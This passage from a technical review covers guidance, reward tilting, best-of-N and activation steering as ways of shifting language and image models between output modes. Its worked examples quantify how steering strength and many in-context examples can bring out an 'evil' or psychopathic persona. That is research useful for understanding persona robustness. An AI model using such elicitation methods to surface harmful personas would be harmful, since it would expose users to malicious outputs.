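In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reach a milder conclusion, that guidance concentrates the output without eliminating all distinct modes. They too model images in general as one normal distribution and images that match the condition as a mixture. They also assume that every mode is as wide as the general distribution and equally far from its centre, with distance measured in units of that width. These assumptions allow an exact solution with two parts. Guidance first moves each mode's centre to ω times its original distance from the general average and widens the mode by a factor of √ω. It then multiplies the density by a factor that is highest at the image the sampler produces when the starting noise is all zeros.

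They prove that this factor never becomes narrower than the modes' original width, however large ω is. But the modes themselves keep moving apart, so a factor of fixed width can still leave a distant mode with almost nothing. In one dimension, their argument extends easily to two well-separated modes of unequal weight. If the weaker mode starts with weight π, guidance leaves it with

Φ(√ω × Φ⁻¹(π))

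where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. This gives:

| Original weight of the weaker mode | At ω = 4 | At ω = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

Under strong guidance, two modes with nearly equal weights both still appear in samples, but a rare mode almost disappears. The weaker mode's basin in the starting noise begins at a boundary Φ⁻¹(π). Guidance pushes that boundary out by a factor of √ω, so the starting noise is less likely to fall beyond it.

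Their experiment used the image model FLUX and prompts with two natural outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated images from 512 starting noises at guidance scales from 1 to 12. As the scale rose, the outcome produced by near-zero noise became more common, but the other still occurred. Their main results cover five prompts that began close to an even split, chosen because they showed the largest increases. The results are therefore good evidence that a second mode survives when the two modes start nearly even, but they provide little evidence about a mode that begins at 5%, like the evil persona in the wallet example.

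The two theories are compatible on the balance between modes. In the simple two-mode case, zero noise leads to the heavier mode, so both theories predict that the heavier mode gains weight. With more modes, the outcome depends on position as well as weight, which is why the middle points on the circle came to dominate even though they started with no more weight than the others.

The two accounts differ about what happens within a mode because they assume different mode widths. Jin and colleagues assume modes narrower than the general distribution, so guidance tightens them. Pfrommer and colleagues assume equally wide modes, which removes the tightening and leaves a mixture of stretching and reweighting. In the single-mode calculation, σ^ω stays at 1 when σ is 1, so the two accounts agree where they overlap. Pfrommer and colleagues call their equal-width assumption unrealistic. Narrower modes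 are probably closer to real images, so late tightening is the better prediction.

### Between classes and within one

Earlier theory couldn't address this question because it gave each class only one mode. In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled each class as a single normal distribution. They proved that if the class centres are nearly at right angles to one another, guidance never lowers the probability that an image generated from the same starting noise belongs to the requested class. This probability approaches 1 as the guidance scale grows. They also proved that guidance reduces the entropy of the output.

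The first result has exceptions. Wu and colleagues found that when three classes lie in a row and guidance is towards the middle one, a strong scale can split that class in two, because the sampler pushes images away from both neighbours. A later and more general analysis, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025), finds that guidance improves class probabilities on average but not for every image.

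These results concern moves between classes, which come mostly from the condition itself. Changing the label from "cat" to "dog" replaces the whole target distribution. With a perfect conditional model, every image at ω = 1 would already show a dog, and a higher guidance scale could only change which dogs appear. Real conditional models are imperfect, so guidance also corrects some images that would not have matched the label.

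Within a class, guidance changes mode weights as a side effect, and the user doesn't choose which mode gains weight. In the two-mode theory, a mode with a weight below 50% only loses more, so guidance never changes which mode is more likely. This doesn't count as a move between modes under the definition used for personas. Someone who wants the rarer outcome would do better to include it in the condition, for example by asking for a fox that faces left.

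### What carries over to text

The tilt carries over most directly to text. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the smallest cases for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. When the text is a single token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Probability moves from outputs the class shares with other classes to outputs only this class produces. If the class shares no outputs with the others, raising the scale above 1 has no effect. With two tokens, guidance does not sample exactly from the tilted distribution, and the same is true for images.

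Both image theories place all modes equally far from the general average, so they don't cover cases where one mode is more distinctive than the other. Suppose a villain persona gives ordinary replies 60% of the time and menacing ones 40% of the time. The villain makes up 5% of the model's output, and the other 95% contains only ordinary replies. An exact tilt at ω = 2 raises the menacing share of the villain's replies from 40% to 96%. Guidance can therefore make a condition's less common mode dominate if that mode is what distinguishes the condition from everything else.

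The early pull towards an average has no direct counterpart in text. A noisy image can drift towards a point between two modes, but no token lies halfway between "yes" and "no". Ordinary language models also have no noise level. The critical windows in which a text's mode becomes settled are the nearest equivalent to the early stage, but they can fall anywhere in the text.

Another difference is that an image sampler adjusts the whole picture at every step, so later steps can partly correct an early bias until the image is deep in one basin. An ordinary language model never revises a token it has written, but it samples each new token with fresh randomness, so its starting point doesn't determine the outcome.

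In masked diffusion models, the share of hidden tokens corresponds to the noise level. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) recommends weak guidance early and stronger guidance in the middle and at the end. In its two-token analysis, the final distribution mostly resembles the one that the late guidance scale would produce on its own. The image results also favour weak guidance early but not strong guidance at the end, so a guidance schedule that works for images may need changing for text.

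## Guidance and reward weighting in text generation

In an ordinary language model, guidance directly changes the next-token probabilities, while reward weighting changes them according to a separate score. Unlike sharpening, both methods let the user choose which behaviour to favour, so they can move a model to a chosen mode. The difficulty depends on how rare that mode was before steering.

### Guidance one token at a time

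Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the image formula to next-token probabilities:

guided log p(token) = log p(token | text) + ω × [log p(token | prompt, text) − log p(token | text)]

The sampler then renormalises and draws a token. Image models need special training to work without a label, but a language model can run without the prompt. Each token takes two passes, one with the prompt and one without. The user can replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what to move away from.

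The effect on modes is easiest to see if the prompt changes only their weights and no output belongs to two modes. The prompt then multiplies the probability of every output in a mode by the same factor. Applying guidance to whole texts gives

guided log-odds = log-odds without the prompt + ω × (change in log-odds due to the prompt)

Suppose an evil persona has a weight of 0.1% without a prompt and 5% with one. Guidance raises that weight to 73% at ω = 2 and 99% at ω = 3, without changing how the persona replies. In this idealised case, guidance moves the model into the evil persona when the prompt alone failed to. Real prompts also change the replies within each mode, and guidance exaggerates those changes too.

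In experiments by Sanchez and colleagues, guidance made models follow prompts more closely. One test gave the assistant GPT4All instructions such as to write a sad response, with its default instructions as the negative prompt. At ω = 3, human judges preferred the guided reply for following the instruction 75% of the time, and it remained as relevant to the user's question. These experiments can't distinguish a move between modes from a sharpening of the current one, because a sad reply could come from a different persona or from the same assistant in a sadder tone.

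Their programming results look more like sharpening. For a small code model, raising ω from 1 to 1.1 increased the share of problems solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share solved in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%. At ω = 2, the figures were 8.6% and 17.6%. The success rate fell to zero on many problems that the model had occasionally solved.

### Contrasting two models

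The two predictions can also come from different models. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each token by its log-probability under a strong "expert" model minus its log-probability under a weaker "amateur". It considers only tokens that the expert finds reasonably likely, because the difference alone can favour absurd ones. A later version, which *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses to avoid toxic text, computes

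(1 + b) × expert score − b × amateur score

This is the guidance formula with ω = 1 + b, where the expert replaces the prompted model and the amateur replaces the unprompted one.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, keep a third model as the base and add the contrast to it:

steered log p = log p + a × (log p⁺ − log p⁻)

Here p⁺ comes from an expert trained on text with the desired property and p⁻ from an anti-expert trained on its opposite. Two such models, each trained on about 4,000 film reviews, were used to steer GPT-2 towards positive sentiment. On prompts that the base model continued positively half the time, steering raised the share of positive continuations to 94%. On prompts that the base model always continued negatively, steering raised the share to 36%. The text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 29 to 46.

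This is good evidence that adjusting output probabilities alone can change which of two alternatives dominates, though sentiment is a much simpler property than a persona. It also fits the log-odds account of commitment, since the same steering strength had less effect when the existing text already favoured the other side.

Some recent work selects between prompts instead of extrapolating from one. *Persona Switch* (2026) has the model write each reasoning step with and without a role-play prompt, then keeps the version with the larger gap between the two most likely tokens. This improved average accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points over the best baseline on each of three models. Because switching depends on the model's confidence, the user doesn't control the persona. Guidance remains uncommon in language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy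 Optimization* (2026), which uses it during reinforcement learning instead.

### What a reward does to mode weights

A reward r(x) tilts the distribution over complete outputs:

π(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

A smaller β gives a stronger tilt. Among all distributions, this one has the highest average reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the original model. Adding up the outputs in each mode gives

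new wₖ ∝ wₖ × average of exp(r(x)/β) over mode k

If all outputs within a mode have the same reward, reward weighting shifts the log-odds of mode A against mode B by (r_A − r_B)/β. It moves probability between the modes without changing the behaviour within either.

If rewards vary within a mode, the tilt also favours that mode's highest-scoring outputs. If the rewards in each mode follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the mode's average exp(reward/β) is μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and tilting raises the mode's mean reward by σ²/β.

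For example, suppose the reward measures how menacing a reply is. The assistant averages 0 and an evil persona averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the evil persona has a weight of 0.1%. Making the two equally likely requires 1/β = 3.45. At that value, the assistant's own replies average 3.45, which is more menacing than the evil persona's average before steering. If the evil persona averaged 20 instead, 1/β would need to be only 0.345, and the assistant's replies would hardly change. A reward can therefore switch a model between modes without much changing the replies within each mode only if it separates the modes much more than it separates replies within them.

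Contrasting two models is also a tilt, with their difference in log-probability as the reward. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this to predict the result of reinforcement learning without running it, by combining models already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and training was ideal, multiplying the models' probability ratios, each raised to its weight, gives exactly the tilted distribution. For 11 such sums of learned rewards, the combination achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training.

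They also tried rewards that were not sums of the old ones. When the existing models covered the new reward poorly, 15 of 27 predictions achieved less than half the gain and were no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Only 3 of 23 predictions failed in both ways when coverage was good. Combining the models more strongly did not close the gap, so extra strength can't make up for a direction that the contrast lacks.

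### Why token-by-token steering is only approximate

A sampler that writes one token at a time has to account for rewards that come later. Under the tilted distribution, the exact probability of the next token is proportional to

p(token) × exp(token's reward/β) × average of exp(later reward/β)

where the average runs over the ways the model would finish the text. The last factor plays the same role as the look-ahead factor in power sampling. Token-by-token methods leave it out.

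*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits for a user who wants exactly one 1. The three valid strings, 100, 010 and 001, should each have a probability of one third. A sampler that only avoids dead ends chooses the first digit with even odds, although two of the three valid strings start with 0. As a result, 100 gets a probability of one half and the other two get a quarter each.

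The missing factor is hard to estimate. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) argues that scoring unfinished text with a reward meant for complete outputs gives noisy signals, and that generating several tokens ahead takes a lot of compute and is unreliable. Its method trains a separate model to estimate the value of each token.

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, search over blocks of tokens instead. Their reward is an answer's log-probability after a note introducing it as an example of excellent reasoning, minus its log-probability after a note announcing wrong reasoning. Like Talwar and colleagues' simple search, the method repeatedly keeps and copies the best partial answers, but ranks them by reward as well as log-probability.

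On MATH500, this beat a search using log-probability alone for all four models and at both strengths tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.0% at the weaker strength and to 64.0% at the stronger one. On GPQA, the weaker strength raised the same model's accuracy from 24.7% to 31.3%, but the stronger one lowered it to 23.5%.

Tan and colleagues prove a bound on the error from ignoring later rewards, but it is loosest at the beginning of a text, which is often where the text commits to a mode. With thousands of tokens still to come, the bound is practically 1, the largest possible error, even if no token's reward exceeds 0.1 nats. Searching for the best score also differs from sampling. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search, even with exact estimates of future reward, earns substantially less reward than sampling from the tilted distribution.

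In practice, the approximation may do little harm. Hamidieh and colleagues compared their token-by-token sampler with the exact product for three combined rewards at two strengths each. The two distributions differed by 0.62 to 2.72 nats per 96-token response, but the average reward hardly changed. In all six cases, the token-by-token version was closer to the model trained by reinforcement learning. But a similar average reward doesn't guarantee similar mode weights. A divergence of 2.72 nats is enough to move all the output into a mode that had a weight of 6.6%.

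### When a text no longer needs guidance

Guidance may matter for only part of a text. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested this by guiding LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, for part of each generation, then letting it finish with the ordinary prompt. They used 13 tasks, such as including certain keywords or expressing a sentiment, with 200 prompts each.

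For prompts that benefited from guidance, most of the gain came early. Switching guidance off at a point chosen for each prompt lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. On the sentiment task, stopping early raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%. In three main groups of tasks, 55% to 78% of the tokens were still hidden at the median switching point. This resembles image guidance, where early steps largely determine the mode. These results count against the earlier advice to use strong guidance at the end, at least for meeting such constraints.

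Many prompts did not need guidance, and in others it had no effect or did harm. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a formula for weak guidance. The change in the chance of success from one guided step is approximately

guidance strength × covariance(guidance direction, later chance of success)

The guidance direction is the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the prompt. The covariance is taken over the possible next steps. Guidance helps if the steps the prompt favours are also the ones that lead to success, and does nothing if every available step has the same chance of success.

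### The cost of reaching a rare mode

However the steering works, moving all the output into a rare mode requires a minimum change to the distribution. If no output belongs to two modes, any distribution q that lies entirely in mode k satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/wₖ) + KL(q ‖ pₖ)

The second term can't be negative, so the sum is at least log(1/wₖ). It equals this minimum when q reproduces the mode exactly, and changing the behaviour within the mode increases it.

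One can also reach the mode by sampling from the original model until it appears, which takes 1/w attempts on average:

| Mode weight | Minimum divergence | Average number of samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 nats | 20 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 nats | 1 billion | 3 billion |

If a mode has a weight of 0.1%, moving 90% of the output to it takes 5.9 nats per text, and moving half takes 2.8. Moving all the output takes 6.9 nats per text, or only 0.014 nats per token if the text is 500 tokens long. A complete change of mode can therefore require very small average changes in the model's predictions, but it is hard to know which predictions to change. Plain resampling avoids that problem but discards about 999 texts for each one it keeps.

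Best-of-N sampling automates the search by generating N outputs and returning the one with the highest reward. It multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, so its divergence from the original model is at most log N. If a mode has 0.1% of the model's probability and N = 1,000, at least one sample belongs to that mode 63% of the time. Best-of-N returns such a sample only if the reward ranks it above the other 999.

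Reweighting a model's own outputs cannot reach a mode whose weight is exactly zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. A modern language model gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero, since the function that converts its scores into probabilities always returns positive numbers. The practical limit is therefore the computation needed to reach an unlikely mode. However, samplers can create zeros by discarding unlikely tokens. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues steer only among the tokens that make up the top 90% of the base model's probability, so they cannot reach a mode that needs any other token.

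### Measuring the weight of a rare mode

Predicting how hard it is to steer a model into a mode requires an estimate of the mode's original probability, which ordinary sampling can't provide for very rare modes. Reweighting the outputs by a known factor makes the estimate easier. If multiplying the probability of every evil answer by 1,000 and renormalizing makes half the output evil, the original probability of an evil answer was about 0.1%.

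Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a more general version of this idea. They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, using 100-token continuations of one story opening:

1. They chose a measurable property, such as a readability score that estimates the age needed to understand a text, and tilted the model towards high or low values of it.
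2. They sampled each tilted distribution with cut-and-rewrite steps like those of Karan and Du's sampler, accepting or rejecting each rewrite by its change in score.
3. They increased the tilt gradually, so that each stage began near its target.
4. They combined the samples from all stages, giving less weight to texts that the tilts had favoured. This recovers probabilities under the original model.

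The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could detect. Its estimates for the rarest scores are probably right only to the order of magnitude, since some changed by nearly their own size when the runs were twice as long.

Many of the stories with extreme readability scores were hard to read for the wrong reason. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which made its score extreme because the formula treats long words as difficult. The model also assigned such texts fairly high probability. A tilt can thus move a model into a mode that satisfies the score but lacks the quality the user wanted.

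Estimating a persona's weight this way would need a graded score. Dorman and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no property gives the sampler no intermediate values to move through. For unsafe text, they suggest tilting towards a related quantity, such as the number of suspicious words.

### Prompting compared with best-of-N

Prompting takes much less compute than drawing many samples, but it may also change things the user did not ask for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured these unrequested changes in a text-rewriting task. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, which together form a four-dimensional goal space. The steering error is the distance in this space between the requested point and the result. It has a component along the requested direction, which measures whether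 the model changed the text too much or too little, and a component at right angles to it, which measures side effects.

Across 2,048 requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing random levels. When asked to make a text harder to read, it also tended to make it more formal, which is another case of traits shifting together without a new persona. Its error was 0.404 when it was asked to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions.

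More detailed prompts helped the smaller Llama-3.1-8B change texts by the right amount, but side effects remained severe. Best-of-N sampling reduced both kinds of error. With four attempts, the small model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts could not bring it below about 0.25. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model can produce well-steered rewrites but rarely does.

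This comparison favours best-of-N, because the method chose among attempts using the same error measure that later scored it. A user with only an approximate measure would gain less. Reinforcement learning did better than best-of-N in a simpler test with two dimensions, lowering the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts. But side effects were slightly larger than before training.

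## Activation steering as a change in the odds between personas

Guidance and reward weighting act on output probabilities, so their effect on mode weights follows from a formula. The effect of activation steering is harder to derive because the vector is added inside the network and the later layers process it before the output. Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering nevertheless multiplies the odds of a persona by the same factor whatever the prompt. This is the strongest theoretical case that activation steering can move a model between modes. Their experiments support the formula well for average answers to yes/no questions, but those averages are far from enough to show a change of persona.

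### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe, which researchers call contrastive activation addition or difference of means, has four steps:

1. Collect examples of a behaviour and of its opposite. For a persona, these can be the same questions with answers that fit the persona and answers that don't.
2. Run the model on all the examples and record its activations at one layer. Bigelow and colleagues record them at the last token, where the answer is.
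3. Average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, d.
4. When the model runs on a new prompt, add m × d to its activations at that layer, where m is the steering strength.

Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels whatever the groups share, such as the topics of the questions. At m = 1, steering shifts an activation by the average difference between the groups. A negative m steers away from the behaviour.

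The examples used to build a steering vector can be chosen in many ways. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use 500 generated texts that display a trait such as joy and average over all the tokens in each. Their contrasting group is either texts with the negated trait or random text from the model being steered. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours with seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well on average, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (almost at right angles) to 0.86. So the fact that a vector works doesn't show that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

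The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked best at one layer in each of their three main models, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and had no clear effect at most other layers.

### The linear representation assumption

The argument for a fixed change in the odds starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. An activation v is then a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

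v = Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ

Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the directions are nearly at right angles, so that changing one concept hardly affects the others. If a linear formula can read the persona from the activation, the persona's log-odds are w · v plus a constant, where w points along the persona's direction d. Steering changes the first term to

w · (v + m d) = w · v + m (w · d)

The added term is a × m, with a = w · d. It doesn't contain v, so it is the same for every prompt. (Positive log-odds favour the target persona here. Some of the paper's own equations reverse the sign.)

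According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), experiments overwhelmingly support linear directions for meaningful concepts. But models also store many features in overlapping directions, so a vector built from a limited set of examples can pick up other features in those examples. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows mathematically that a concept's steering vectors are parallel, as the argument requires, if the concept is statistically independent of all others, but can spread over as many as 2^k dimensions if it depends directly on k other yes-or-no concepts. The traits of a persona, such as cruelty and dishonesty, tend to occur together, so a single direction is less likely to capture one of them cleanly.

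Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach a similar result from a different starting point. They analyse a simplified model that has learned the probability of the next token in every context perfectly. Before renormalising, steering gives

steered log p(token) = log p(token) + m × M(token)

Here M(token) is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the behaviour, minus its average after contexts that don't. This has the same form as DExperts, with two sets of examples in place of the expert and the anti-expert, so activation steering is a tilt in this model. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as m grows.

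M also differs between tokens that express the same concept. Suppose two "evil" words start out equally likely, and M is 2 for one and 1 for the other. At m = 3, the first is 20 times as likely as the second. So steering both raises the concept's weight and concentrates the concept's probability on its most distinctive words. Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes only the first effect. If real models behave like the simplified one, steering moves the model between modes and sharpens its output at the same time.

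### Steering as prior, context as evidence

Bayes' rule again splits the log-odds into a starting value and evidence, as it did for a text that commits to a mode. There, the evidence came from the model's own writing. Here, it comes from the user's prompt, x:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Here c is the target persona and c′ is everything else the model might do. On the right, the first term is the prior, or starting log-odds, and the second is the evidence, or how much better c explains the prompt than c′ does. Steering adds an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt, so it has the same effect as changing the prior.

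Prompts can supply evidence through in-context examples, which are questions already answered as the persona would answer them. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. In practice, models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the n-th example contributes A × n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

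A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γ N^(1−α)

where γ stands for A / (1 − α). The full formula is then

log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds without steering or examples. As an illustration, take b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and an exponent of 0.5. The persona's probability is then:

| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
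| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

Adding 1 to the steering strength does as much as going from 0 examples to 4, from 4 to 16, or from 16 to 36. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, a user needs 16 examples to bring out the persona, compared with 4 at m = 1 and 36 at m = −1. Steering a model away from a harmful persona therefore makes the persona harder to bring out with examples, but under this formula a long enough prompt still succeeds.

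On a chart of steering strength against number of examples, these crossover points form a boundary, with the persona rare on one side and dominant on the other. The log-odds change gradually across the boundary, but converting them to probabilities makes it look sharp. Raising the log-odds from −12 to −8 leaves the persona's probability below 0.04%, while raising them from −2 to 2 takes it from 12% to 88%. The same small increase in steering can therefore have no visible effect on one prompt and a large effect on another. The probability still changes continuously, and in this example one unit of steering never changes it by more than 46 percentage points.

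Researchers disagree about whether models treat context as Bayesian evidence. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy. If a learner draws the next data point from its own predictions and updates on it, its predictions should on average stay the same. They found violations in language models and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The formula can still hold, because it only requires the two effects to add up in log-odds. It already departs from an ideal Bayesian learner by discounting later examples, since an ideal learner would count every independent example in full.

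### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on questions that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. Five sets of 1,000 questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements in each set and "no" to the rest. They averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination of steering strength and number of examples, up to 128.

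They fitted the four parameters separately for each model and question set, using 725 of these averages. To test the predictions, they repeatedly held out a few neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the formula to the rest. The correlations between predictions and results were:

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
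| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B also gave 0.98, although it took on the personas after only a few examples. The formula did nearly as well, at 0.96, on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. It did worse, at 0.87, on traits the model already tended to express.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because models gave the persona's answer almost 100% of the time over much of the tested range, and many S-shaped formulas would reproduce that plateau. Most held-out strengths also lay between strengths used for fitting. The crossover correlations are better evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up, because they concern the location of the boundary. If steering instead increased the effect of each example, its own effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples. A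 direct comparison with a formula of that kind would test additivity more firmly.

The rule also holds only for moderate steering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, answers drifted towards chance. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas non-linearly or not at all, or that the steering vectors may have missed the right direction. The formula can describe such a model by setting a to zero, but it can't predict which models will respond to steering.

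### A changed answer is not yet a changed persona

The formula treats the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona. This assumes that the persona always gives the matching answer and that nothing else does. But steering can change an answer without changing the persona.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a striking case. They built vectors from questions about whether behaviour in a given situation was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers always labelled A, B and C in that order. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. If steering had changed the model's judgement, it should have favoured the same meaning under a new letter. Instead, it mostly favoured the old letter:

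| | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Five reassigned labellings | 3.00 to 4.13 | −0.97 to 2.18 |

The numbers are changes in log-likelihood relative to the alternative answer, in nats per token, averaged over four models. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. The problem is not universal, since steering followed the meaning on another set of questions, which asked whether actions were bad, acceptable or good.

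Bigelow and colleagues' design partly protects against this bias. The persona says "yes" to only half the statements, so a vector that merely promoted "yes" would raise the score on one half and lower it on the other. Balancing the answers doesn't remove the bias completely, though. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also balanced their answer options and still found models easier to steer when the target answer was a particular word or letter. The preferred letter varied from one behaviour to another.

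Even an answer that changes for the right reason is weak evidence of which persona produced it, because a psychopathic persona and an assistant with less concern for others could agree with the same statement. Gao and colleagues also applied published vectors to two Llama-2 models and found that a refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice answers without increasing refusals in open-ended replies, while a sycophancy vector did the reverse.

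Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose a stricter test of whether later computation uses the new state. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They edited the model's internal record of one written state, leaving the text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer.

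Shih and colleagues tested steering vectors on two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between activations with and without good examples of the task. When the vectors were shrunk to that natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the activation from the same layer of a successful run also did almost nothing. Steering therefore did not behave like restoring the state the model is naturally in when it does the task.

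The size problem may not apply to Bigelow and colleagues' vectors, which changed answers at strengths of 1 or less, where the added vector is no larger than the average gap between the two groups of examples. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task per model, and neither task involved personas. But their criterion can still be applied to personas. A model that has taken on a new persona should pursue that persona's goals in a situation the vector's examples never covered, and change its behaviour appropriately when the situation changes.

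### Averages hide differences between questions

If steering changes only the prior, the log-odds should rise by the same amount for every question. Braun and colleagues measured the change for each question, using Llama-2-7B and 36 question sets similar in kind to those of Bigelow and colleagues. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was lower where the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions across questions. In a related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

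This contradicts a constant shift as a general rule, but the formula may still describe averages, which Bigelow and colleagues say it fits best. In the worked example, suppose that each unit of steering adds 1 nat for half the questions and 3 nats for the rest. At m = 2, the persona's answer has a probability of 12% on the first half and 88% on the second. The average is 50%, the same as if every question had shifted by 2 nats per unit.

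Tan and colleagues found that, for some behaviours, the questions formed two clusters, with steering working in one and sometimes backfiring in the other. The clusters separate questions by how they respond to the vector, so they are not evidence for two modes, which would split the replies to a single question.

### More than two personas

Because the formula has only two options, the target persona and everything else, it can't show where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a model has an assistant, a cynic and a psychopath, with weights of 90%, 8% and 2%. A vector built for the psychopath adds 2 nats per unit of strength to the psychopath's log-odds against the assistant. Because the directions overlap, it also adds 1.5 nats to the cynic's:

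| Steering strength | Assistant | Cynic | Psychopath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 35% | 64% |

At a strength of 2, the most likely persona is the cynic, although the steering was aimed at the psychopath. If the cynic agrees with many of the psychopath's statements, much of its output will count as a success on yes/no questions. The psychopath's log-odds against all other personas combined also no longer rise linearly with steering strength.

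Experiments with more than two options show that this concern is realistic. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B between days of the week, months, letters and ages. The activations for the days formed a loop. Steering straight from one day to another cut across the loop, and probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Steering along the loop instead moved probability smoothly from one day to the next. Personas have no such obvious order, but the results show that a straight path between two concepts can pass through unintended behaviour.

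### Data that could tell switching from sliding

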